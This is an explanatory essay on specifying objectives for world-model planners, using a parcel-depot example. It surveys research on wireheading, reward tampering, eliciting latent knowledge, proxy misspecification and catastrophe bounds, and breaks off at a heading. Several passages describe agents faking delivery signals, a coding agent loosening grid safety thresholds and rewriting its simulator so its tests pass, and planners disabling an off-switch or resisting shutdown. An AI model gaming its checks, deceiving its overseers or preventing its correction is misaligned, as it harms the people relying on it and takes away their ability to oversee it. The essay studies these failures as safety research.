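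Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that even a utility over states can reward self-delusion, because the sensors are part of the world's state. If the depot's utility counts "delivered" entries in the model's representation of the scanner log, the planner goes back to scanning labels in the yard. Their proof that an agent has no incentive to delude itself requires a utility that ignores the condition of the sensors. To write such a utility, designers must know which parts of the latent state describe sensors, and they may not know this when the model is a neural network.

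Everitt and Hutter's own proposal avoids this requirement. Their agent learns the utility from rewards, but it may take an action only if the rewards it predicts match those it would expect from its beliefs about the true utility. Suppose the model predicts with 99 percent probability that a scan in the yard will produce a "delivered" signal, but the agent assigns only a 2 percent probability to the manager counting a parcel in the yard as delivered. The agent then may not perform the scan. In experiments with 7 possible rewards and 10 candidate utility functions, two well-chosen situations without tampering were enough to make the two sets of beliefs consistent. A real depot would need far more candidates, and designers would have to exclude or heavily discount those that value the signal itself, because those utilities are consistent with any signal, even a faked one.

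### Tampering with the objective or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it edits the code that counts parcels, and with the inputs if it scans labels in the yard. If the depot's planner scores predicted futures with its current objective, it has no reason to edit the code, because rewriting the counter delivers no parcels and so doesn't raise that score. It could still tamper with the inputs, so those need separate protection.

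In their example, an agent on a grid earns points for pushing diamonds into a goal area and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. It earns the most by covering its entire view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has less incentive to do this when it needs the same camera to navigate. The depot's planner lacks this reason not to tamper with its scanner, because it steers by the cameras and uses the scanner only to count deliveries.

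They also examine Hibbard's remedy, which computes the reward from the agent's belief state, and find that it depends on two conditions. The reward function has to interpret the beliefs accurately, or the agent may seek out belief states that the reward function misinterprets. The beliefs also have to represent progress on the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

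This explains the parcels in the lobby. If customers' complaints about missing parcels reach the model the next morning, it can predict them better by distinguishing parcels left in the lobby from parcels handed to the customer. If the complaints go to a call center whose records the model never sees, learning the difference won't improve its predictions, however much other data it has. Engineers can therefore improve the objective by adding the right observations to the training data, even before they change the utility.

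### When the model's categories change

New data can also break a utility that engineers have already attached to the model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its utility defines by the movement of atoms. If new data leads the agent to switch to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its utility no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects a model uses to describe the world.

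He proposes translating the utility. A map $\phi$ assigns each state $s$ of the new model a probability distribution over the states $s'$ of the old one, which gives

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

An algorithm chooses $\phi$ and a map in the other direction so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells, wants to stand at the right end, and then learns that there are five cells. The best map found in ten runs matches the right end of the new corridor to the right end of the old one, so the agent still aims for the right end. The map splits the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. If the goal had been the third of the four cells, this map would give the new third cell a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth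 cell a utility of 1. The agent would then go to the fourth cell, which is one defensible reading of the goal among others.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. The method also uses only the structure of the two models. Suppose the depot's old model had one category, "delivered", and its new one distinguishes delivery to the customer's hands, a parcel locker and the lobby. If the old category covered all three, the map would count all three as delivered. The manager would accept the locker but not the lobby, and neither model contains that preference.

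### Values that refer to a person's own model

The manager's preference depends on her own understanding of deliveries. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "pointers problem" for the difficulty of connecting such values to an AI system's model. His post *The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical AI system that shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a country that the snapshots barely show, so the person ranks it about as high as a similar world without the genocide, despite strongly preferring the latter.

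People care about things they believe exist beyond the pictures, and they describe those things with variables from their own mental models. The AI system's model may have no matching variable. The person may also not have worked out the variable's value. For example, the manager may never have considered whether a parcel counts as delivered when a neighbor's child accepts it. Her concept may also fit the world badly, as when she thinks of each customer as one person but some orders come from offices where 20 people share an account.

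Some researchers expect good predictive models to learn many of the concepts that people use, because those concepts summarize the world efficiently. That is plausible for vans, doors and parcels, but less so for a delivery that the customer would consider acceptable. Even if the model contains the right concept, someone still has to find it in the model. It is also unclear how many such concepts a safe utility must include.

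### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the case in which the model already contains the relevant fact. In its example, as summarized in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a vault holds a diamond and automated defenses against thieves. A predictor takes in video from a camera and a plan for operating the defenses, and predicts the next frames. A planner looks for plans after which the predicted video still shows the diamond. One such plan places a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera.

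To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the screen. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report such facts honestly. The obvious method is to train a second network, called a reporter, on cases that people have labeled, so that it takes the predictor's latent state as input and outputs whether the diamond is still there. But the reporter could instead learn to predict whether a person watching the video would think the diamond was there.

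Suppose the depot's manager labels 10,000 past deliveries from scanner logs and photographs, and is fooled 20 times. An honest reporter, which gives the parcels' true locations, disagrees with 20 of her labels, whereas a reporter that predicts her judgment matches them all. Training on her labels therefore favors the second reporter. If she corrects the 20 labels, the honest reporter matches every label, but so does one that predicts what a very careful manager would conclude. These two give different answers only when a plan would fool the careful manager as well. The honest reporter might be simpler to learn, because the model must represent the parcels' locations anyway, but a model that predicts people's behavior may also represent their opinions.

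Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a possible solution, which is to look at why the model makes its prediction. Ordinarily, the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond stays in the vault. If it makes the same prediction for a different reason, engineers treat the case as suspect. In the depot, the model normally predicts a "delivered" signal because a van will reach an address. In the yard plan, it predicts the signal even though no van leaves, so a detector should flag the plan. The detector might also flag a genuine delivery the first time the depot uses a bicycle, because the reason for the signal would be new then too.

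### A fixed cost module and a changing model

In LeCun's architecture, the intrinsic cost never changes, but the world model that supplies its inputs can keep learning. Everitt and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One version of the model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If engineers replace the first version with the second, a fixed reward equal to the first number falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the world nor the belief has changed. The agent then has a reason to do the opposite of what it did before.

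Accurate prediction does not prevent such changes. Let $E$ be the encoder that turns observations into latent states and $F$ the predictor. For any reversible relabeling $R$ of the latent states, engineers could use

$$E'(o) = R(E(o)), \qquad F'(z,a) = R\big(F(R^{-1}(z),a)\big).$$

A retrained world model can make the same forecasts as before but encode each state as $R(z)$ instead of $z$, so a fixed cost $C$ receives a different input for the same situation. Training usually changes a network in small steps, so the meaning of the cost is more likely to drift than to change suddenly. Engineers can check for drift by scoring a set of known situations after each update, but this doesn't cover other situations.

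Designers could also freeze the encoder, as the V-JEPA 2 team did before training the action predictor. The coordinates then keep their meaning, but if the encoder discards the difference between a delivery left in the lobby and one placed in the customer's hands, nothing trained on its output can recover it. Retraining the cost after each encoder update avoids this, but the cost is then no longer fixed, and its quality depends on the new labels. A cost computed from raw sensor data doesn't depend on the encoder, but the agent can again lower it by manipulating its own inputs, as in the delusion box.

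An agent that expects its model to change may also try to stop the change. Everitt and colleagues show that stopping it can be an instrumental goal if the agent scores the future with its current model and expects a later model to choose its later actions. The goal disappears if designers make the agent plan as though its current model would choose all its later actions. This result requires a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. Planning this way makes the agent indifferent to updates, but does not ensure that the cost keeps the same meaning after them.

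### Ways to attach a goal to a model

Goal images largely avoid the problem of changing coordinates because engineers can encode the photograph again after a model update, which moves the target along with the other latent states. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA show that this can work for simple tasks with objects. But a photograph can't express a deadline. A photograph of a parcel on a doormat also specifies the light and the color of the mat, and doesn't show whose door it is. The distance between latent states determines which of these differences count, and a picture of a parcel held in front of the camera might also match the target.

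Engineers can instead train a classifier on latent states that people or instruments have labeled. Dreamer 4's reward model is similar, and it benefited from reliable labels because Minecraft knows exactly which items a player has obtained. The depot's labels come from a log that can be wrong. A planner can exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the world model's. If it mistakes 1 in 10,000 undelivered parcels for delivered ones, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 8,000 failed plans looks successful is

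$$1 - 0.9999^{8000} \approx 0.55.$$

A sentence such as "the customer has the parcel" can express things that a photograph can't, including deadlines. Hibbard suggested text as one way to specify what a utility refers to, and left the matching to recognition algorithms. Language models can now do much of this matching, as in SafePred. The variables in LawZero's Scientist AI are themselves statements in ordinary language. Words keep their meaning through retraining better than positions in a latent vector do, but the planner still depends on how the language model interprets them. If an inconsistent model assigns probability 0.9 to "parcel 12 has arrived" and 0.3 to "parcel 12 has not arrived", a plan's score is 0.9 if the manager chose the first sentence and 0.7 (1 − 0.3) if the manager chose the second.

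Interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a network represent, could let engineers attach the utility directly to the right variable. They could test a candidate variable by changing only the scanner signal in an imagined state, and then only the parcel's location. A variable that means "delivered" should change with the location but not with the signal. To run this test, engineers must already know how to edit the signal and the location separately in the latent state.

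*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) suggests finding the operator inside the world model and inferring the utility from what the operator does there. It favors utilities that are simple and that the operator pursues well:

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does better than the operator under } U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. If 1 in 1,000 random policies would deliver more parcels than the manager, while half of them would keep the office lights on longer, then "deliver parcels" gets 500 times the weight of "keep the lights on", assuming that both are equally simple. The planner would then maximize the inferred utility over sequences of latent states.

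The proposal's developers implemented it only for a very small example. They warn that the method might pick out a chess program or evolution instead of the operator, and that the preference for simple utilities could lead to strange results if the model's categories differ greatly from people's. They also say it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running inside a neural world model, which the method must do to find the operator.

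## Whether the utility can be specified correctly

Even if the depot's world model can distinguish a parcel in a customer's hands from one in a lobby, and that distinction keeps its meaning when engineers retrain the model, the manager still has to write down everything she cares about and how much each thing matters. The result is a proxy, an objective that stands in for what she wants. If it counts only on-time deliveries, the planner will give no weight to exhausted loaders, blocked driveways or worn tires.

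Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing an AI's objective to drafting a contract, since both turn intentions into terms for someone or something else to act on. Contracts and objectives both leave gaps, but a driver whose contract says only "deliver by 18:00" knows not to cut across a playground, while a planner has only the terms in its objective.

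### Utilities that omit something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when such omissions do serious damage. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only $J < L$ of them. True utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it covers. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The optimizer maximizes the proxy.

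Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, so true utility is the sum of the four. The proxy is the sum of only revenue and quality. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a true utility of 16. As the system shifts users' attention toward revenue and quality, true utility rises to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then at 10 and can still rise. It peaks at 14.1, when revenue and quality are about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are both 0. True utility is then also 14.1, lower than the initial 16.

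Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility must eventually fall below any level one cares to name if three conditions hold:

- Tradeoffs eventually turn bad. For every level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
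- The proxy stays fixed while the optimizer pushes it to its limit.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition. In the depot, the first hour of overtime might deliver 20 parcels and barely tire the loaders, while the fifth might deliver 2 and leave them too tired to work safely. The condition fails if two attributes always trade one for one. If utility is $a+b$ and resources limit $a+b$ to 10, an optimizer that scores only $a$ can keep raising it forever by lowering $b$, without reducing the total.

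If no attribute can fall below zero, the recommender doesn't meet the second condition, so its loss stays small. The third condition, that the proxy always rises with the attributes it covers, matters for bounded objectives. The theorem doesn't apply to an objective that stops rewarding deliveries at 100 parcels, although a planner may still sacrifice a great deal to reach 100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the loss. If the optimizer leaves every omitted attribute as it was, a gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in true utility. But someone then has to protect attributes that nobody listed. Alternatively, people can revise the proxy at regular intervals. That alone guarantees nothing, because an optimizer could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first revision. The guarantee requires an efficient optimizer, which lowers omitted attributes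 only as far as the proxy's gains require. People should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the attribute, $U$ is true utility and $C$ measures the use of resources. In the recommender, the sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers chose the right proxy to begin with. Once all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and the designers should switch the system off. They end up with 20 if they do and 14.1 if they leave it running.

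To use this method, people have to know which attributes matter most at the moment and revise the proxy faster than the optimizer changes the world. The optimizer must also leave them able to revise the proxy. A planner that sends a van to bay 4 does not leave them able to do this.

### When a bad result is a catastrophe

The recommender's loss of 1.9 points is not catastrophic. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine when a wrong objective leads to something far worse. They study objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. A utility over world states is consequentialist, but training a system to imitate people's actions is not, because it scores the actions themselves.

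They define catastrophe using two reference points on a scale of true reward from −1 to 1. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best average result when an agent knows the environment fully but maximizes a reward function that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which can be anywhere between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the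 agent maximizes the uninformed reward function.

In this account, an agent causes harm because it is good at optimizing its proxy objective. In the main example, a power company puts a coding agent in charge of the software that runs an electricity grid. The proxy rewards the agent for few outages and for code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes improve its score but make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent acting at random would probably not cause this harm, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

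The grid is hypothetical, but Marklund and colleagues compare it to reports of agents that modified the tests scoring their code. They cite ImpossibleBench (2026), in which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measure how readily language models exploit test cases. Such behavior doesn't always mean the objective was wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends tracing each failure to specification, learning, execution or a combination. The specification was at fault if training rewarded passing a test by any means, while learning was at fault if training penalized changes to tests but the agent learned to avoid only obvious changes.

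The three researchers have since proposed a different definition. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call a definition based on the pursuit of an unrelated goal problematic, because it depends on what such an agent would achieve in a particular environment. They now use the baseline value $V^\emptyset$, which is the result if nobody deploys an agent, and the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

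$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

In the grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A result of 3.9 is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.5, while a small accident that lowers the result to 7.7 is catastrophic only to degree 0.01 or so. In Minecraft, a random arrangement of blocks would replace a city that players had built. The players would lose everything they had built, but the result would probably contain nothing they especially hate. This fits the usual worry that misaligned AI destroys what people value as a side effect.

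### How much information a safe proxy needs

The earlier paper uses the earlier definition to prove a lower bound on the information in a safe proxy. Let $r^*$ be the true reward function and $\hat r$ the proxy. Their mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If performance is at or above the threshold, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right),$$

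$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The attainability of an outcome is the probability that an agent could bring about the outcome if the agent knew the environment and tried to, averaged over the environments that might be real. In the formula, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest attainability of any outcome.

To see why the bound has two factors, suppose all possible outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups and the environment allows only the outcomes in one group. The agent will find out which group that is, but the designer has to write the proxy beforehand, so the proxy must identify a good outcome in every group. If rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs a billion times as much information as it would for one group.

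With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion, the information for one group is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

The bound is therefore about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A language model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 2 gigabytes, so this is not a prohibitive size for a proxy. But the bound is only a minimum, and a proxy with that much information could still be unsafe.

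Marklund and colleagues are far more pessimistic about the coding agent. They estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. For the second factor in the bound to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Such a small value is hard to believe because the term includes half the standard deviation of the true reward under an arbitrary goal. If that standard deviation were just 0.001, the second factor could be at most 4.5 bits. A prohibitive bound would then require very low attainability. With the original baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion billion, the bound is about 290,000 terabytes.

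### Independent rewards, a fixed proxy and a perfect optimizer

Such low attainability is easy to get, but only because the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, so under this assumption two records that differ in one harmless log entry have unrelated rewards. The bound then grows with irrelevant detail. Suppose the depot's outcomes record whether each of 100 customers' dogs barks, with even odds for each dog and no way for the agent to affect it. Then no outcome has an attainability above $2^{-100}$, and with the other numbers as before, the bound is about $3 \times 10^{30}$ bits.

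Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell share a reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound then depends on how attainable the cells are. If the manager doesn't care about barking, all outcomes in which 100 parcels arrive and nothing else important changes can form one cell. If a capable agent can reach that cell 90 percent of the time, the bound is at most 2.6 bits.

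They still expect such generalization to help little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyze, an environment that allows one outcome in a cell allows all of them, so the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. This doesn't hold in the dog example, because only one pattern of barking is possible on any given day, but the agent can reach the cell whichever pattern occurs. The size of the bound therefore depends largely on how many differences between outcomes people don't care about, and the paper doesn't estimate that number for any real task.

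The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the environment makes possible. But as Marklund and colleagues point out in the later paper, people evolved to fit their environment and have also changed it to suit their needs. Good outcomes may therefore be easier to reach than the theorem implies.

Another assumption is that the designer specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Suppose that, in the example with a billion groups, the agent could first find out which group the environment allows and then ask the designer about it. The lower bound would fall from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits, because the agent would no longer need information about the groups its environment rules out.

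Finally, the agent in the theorem knows its environment completely and finds the best policy for the proxy. None of the robot planners described earlier comes close. Still, the theorem describes an explicit planner better than it describes most current AI systems. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then freeze the weights, so the deployed system doesn't explicitly maximize an objective. They leave open when such systems are safe. LeCun's agent, by contrast, optimizes a stated objective while it runs, so a better search exploits the objective's mistakes more fully.

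### The Goldilocks theorem

Limited optimization restricts how hard the planner searches for high scores. Marklund and colleagues show that the right amount of it can make even a poor proxy useful. They start with the policies that look best before the agent has any information and let $P_0$ give each of them equal probability. The agent then chooses the distribution over policies $P$ that maximizes

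$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The first term rewards a high proxy score, and the second penalizes moving away from $P_0$. The number $\lambda$ sets the optimization pressure. The solution weights each starting policy by $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the policy's expected proxy reward.

According to the Goldilocks theorem, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy with no more than that amount lets the agent do better than $V_0$ at some level of pressure. The only condition is that some starting policies may turn out better than others.

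Suppose the depot has 1,000 starting plans. Of these, 500 would each deliver 80 parcels and 499 would each deliver 90. The remaining plan would fake 100 "delivered" signals and deliver nothing. The proxy is the number of signals divided by 100.

| Optimization pressure $\lambda$ | Expected parcels delivered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9 |
| 20 | 87.7 |
| 40 | 81.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 |

At a pressure of 20, the planner favors plans that deliver 90 parcels and rarely chooses the fake plan, but at 100 it chooses the fake plan almost every time.

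The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. The gain may be tiny, and the manager can't work out the best pressure without knowing how many plans involve faked deliveries and how well those plans score. Developers already limit optimization by stopping training early or keeping a language model close to its pretrained behavior. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits what the system can achieve.

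### Byrnes and LeCun on the intrinsic cost

LeCun's intrinsic cost is a fixed proxy that is supposed to include people's welfare. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write that part. LeCun's 2022 paper devotes only a few phrases to it, so Byrnes guesses that people would label video frames by how happy or distressed the humans in them seem, and that engineers would train a network on these labels and then freeze it. An agent could satisfy such a network by keeping people on heroin so that they seem deliriously happy and thank it for more.

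Byrnes expects two kinds of error. The frozen network may misjudge situations unlike those in its training data, and the critic may misjudge the future cost of unfamiliar plans. The planner can exploit both. Costs for the agent's own needs, such as its energy supply, also give the agent reasons to resist its operators. Byrnes thinks researchers should stop other work on the architecture until they know how to write a safe cost.

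LeCun replies to such worries that engineers will refine the guardrails as they refined aircraft. The comparison works for faults that show up in tests and do little damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on regular revisions gives it some support, as long as the revisions keep up with the optimizer. But unlike an aircraft, a planner in effect searches for conditions its designers forgot to test, whenever those conditions lower its predicted cost. Marklund and colleagues accept that engineers can usually fix a failure once they have found it, but think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. Tests of capable agents can also do damage outside the test environment, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

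Byrnes's argument is also limited. He criticizes one reading of a brief proposal, which he says would be easy to improve, and doesn't prove that repeated improvements could never make the cost function safe enough. The dispute is largely about whether engineers will notice serious failures while the damage is still small. LeCun's approach is reasonable for a slow robot arm, because engineers probably will notice in time. It is much less reassuring for a planner that can score better by keeping its operators from noticing failures.

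### Writing the objective or learning it from people

Hand-written objectives work best when a task has few important attributes and engineers can measure them. For example, a robot can be given the objective of minimizing the distance between its predicted state and a photograph of the goal. But no list of attributes will cover everything a fleet of vans can affect.

Engineers could instead show people rollouts generated by the world model, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model on the answers. The manager could then reject a route across a playground before any van took it. But she can judge only what the rollout shows, and she may approve a route whose effects the world model has predicted incorrectly.

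A reward model can also agree closely with people overall and still mislead a planner. Marklund and colleagues cite a paper by Fluri and colleagues (2025) whose subtitle is "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is how far a result falls short of the best possible one. Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 plans and is right about all but one, which it scores at 100 parcels when the plan delivers only 40. Its average error is 0.006 parcels. If no other plan delivers more than 97, a thorough planner will choose the one that delivers 40.

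People's judgments may also mix up what they want with how they usually get it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which even a slight mix-up leads to very poor results, and explains how a common method of learning rewards can cause the mix-up. The depot's manager might rate plans more highly when vans leave the yard promptly, because this usually helps deliveries. Suppose the learned reward gives 1 point for each delivery and 0.05 points for each departure. Delivering 100 parcels with 40 departures scores 102. If 10 vans each drive out of the gate and back 30 times an hour for 8 hours, their 2,400 departures score 120 without any deliveries.

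Guaranteed Safe AI is a research program that adds a safety specification and a verifier to a world model. The specification defines in mathematical terms what the system must not do. Before the agent acts, the verifier has to prove that its plan meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below a set limit. The proof is only as reliable as the world model, and it can't make up for a bad specification. "No van enters the pedestrian street" is fairly easy to formalize, but "no plan harms anyone" brings back the problem of specifying the utility correctly. The advantage is that people can safely make the specification too strict. If it permits only routes that the manager has checked, forgetting a safe route prevents some deliveries but harms nobody.

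### Keeping the objective uncertain

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that instead of having a fixed objective, a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behavior. An assistance game is a mathematical version of this in which a person and a robot have the same payoff but, in the basic version, only the person knows what it is.

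This uncertainty can remove the planner's reason for visiting bay 4. Suppose the planner assigns a 90 percent chance that carrying on is worth 10 points to the manager and a 10 percent chance that it is worth $-30$. Disabling the switch and carrying on then has an expected value of $9 - 3 = 6$, while leaving the switch working has an expected value of 9 if the operator stops the planner only when carrying on would do harm.

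Operators also make mistakes. If the operator decides wrongly with probability $e$, whether carrying on is good or bad, leaving the switch working is worth $9 - 12e$, compared with 6 for disabling it. The planner therefore prefers a working switch only if $e$ is below 25 percent. Once the planner is 99 percent sure that carrying on is good, $e$ must be below about 3 percent. The protection weakens as the planner grows more confident, even when its confidence is misplaced.

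Assistance games also need a suitable prior, since a planner can't learn preferences that its prior rules out. The planner's uncertainty matters only while it can still learn more. If it can't, Russell explains, it can average over the possible objectives and maximize the result, just as it would maximize a fixed objective. He lists open problems including conflicts between people's preferences and the risk that AI systems will change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He thinks social media algorithms that maximize clicks already manipulate users into clicking more predictably.

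Marklund and colleagues also favor having the agent learn people's preferences after deployment. People could correct the agent as they watch it work, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and look for evidence of those preferences in its surroundings. The researchers leave open the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe.

The manager would need 74 years to supply 2.3 billion bits at one yes-or-no answer per second. The agent therefore has to ask mainly about situations it is likely to face and apply each answer to similar cases. It also has to ask before doing anything irreversible, so it has to recognize when it is unsure. If a "yes" from the manager lets the planner choose a higher-scoring plan, the planner has an incentive to word its questions so that she agrees.

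## Objectives limited in amount, time and side effects

The manager could skip most of those questions if the agent only did small jobs. She wants 100 parcels delivered by 18:00 and the rest of the town left alone, so the agent might not need to know how she weighs a playground against a parcel locker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an AI built for such jobs a task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). People give it one order at a time, and it can complete each one with limited effort and resources.

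Designers can limit an objective in at least five ways. In the table, $n$ is the number of parcels delivered, $r_t$ the reward at time $t$, $T$ the deadline, $A_{\text{depot}}$ the set of permitted actions, $R$ the reward for the task, and $d$ a measure of side effects with weight $\lambda$.

| Limit | Formula | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value | $U = 1 - e^{-n/50}$ | The 1,000th parcel still raises the score |
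| Target quantity | $U = 1$ if $n \ge 100$, otherwise 0 | The planner buys a van it hardly needs |
| Deadline | $U = \sum_{t \le T} r_t$ | The planner ruins the batteries just before 18:00 |
| Restricted domain | $a_t \in A_{\text{depot}}$ | A permitted charging trip cuts the console's power |
| Side-effect penalty | $U = R - \lambda d$ | The planner does damage that $d$ leaves out |

### Ceilings and targets

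A maximum value alone does very little to limit a planner's behavior, because the planner's choices depend only on how its options compare. If the depot could never deliver more than a million parcels, the objective $n/1{,}000{,}000$ would have a maximum of 1, but the planner would make the same choices as it would with $n$.

A curve that flattens out, such as the first formula in the table, makes later parcels worth less. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper about AI systems that improve themselves, compares a score that has a maximum to an exam marked out of 100, where each extra hour of study adds fewer marks than the one before. A student eventually stops studying because she values her time, but the planner keeps going for any gain, however small, unless someone adds a penalty for continuing to its objective.

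The same is true of a target. Suppose the objective scores 1 if 100 parcels arrive by 18:00 and 0 otherwise. The depot's current vans give a 99.0 percent chance of success, and one more van would raise it to 99.9 percent. The planner buys the van, because this raises the expected score from 0.990 to 0.999 and the objective does not include money. It would also buy another van that raised the chance to 99.99 percent.

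Engineers can stop this by subtracting 0.01 for each van. The first extra van then gains 0.009 but incurs a penalty of 0.01, so the planner doesn't use it. But the penalty applies only to vans. If reserving every public charger in town for the afternoon carries no penalty and raises the chance of success to 99.5 percent, the planner reserves them all, and other drivers can't charge their cars. Engineers could add penalties for using chargers, parking spaces and the loaders' overtime, but they would again be listing everything a fleet of vans can affect.

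The planner also does not stop when the last parcel arrives. If the model assigns a 99.9 percent probability to customers having all 100 parcels, the planner can raise that figure by phoning them repeatedly. Engineers could end the task at the 100th "delivered" signal, but then the planner can finish early by scanning the labels in the yard instead of delivering the parcels. Satisficers and quantilizers are a separate remedy that restricts the search without changing the objective.

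### Keeping a quantity near a set point

An objective can also penalize overshooting. Living things keep their temperature, blood sugar and so on within a range, which biologists call homeostasis. The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have several such goals. Too much of a quantity is then as bad as too little, which reduces the incentive for extreme behavior. If the depot's agent has to keep a storage battery near half full, it gains nothing by charging the battery fully.

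With several quantities, the agent's behavior depends on how the penalty combines their deviations from target. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a general formula in which the designer can raise the total deviation to a power. With squared deviations, being 10 units off on one quantity gives a penalty of 100, while being 5 units off on each of two gives 50, so the agent has a reason to balance them. If the penalty is the sum of the deviations, it is 10 in both cases, and the agent can neglect one quantity entirely.

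A set-point agent is still an optimizer, though. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that minimizing deviation and maximizing reward come to the same thing if the reward is the reduction in deviation. Let $d(H_t)$ be the distance from the set point at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount rate. If the agent ends at the set point after $n$ steps, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,[d(H_t)-d(H_{t+1})] = d(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,d(H_{t+1}).$$

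The agent can't change its starting distance $d(H_0)$, so maximizing the left side minimizes the total deviation on the right. A planner with this objective would still gain from a spare battery, a second grid connection and more accurate sensors. The job also never ends, because the level can drift at any time, so the planner always has a reason to keep itself switched on.

### The BioBlue experiments

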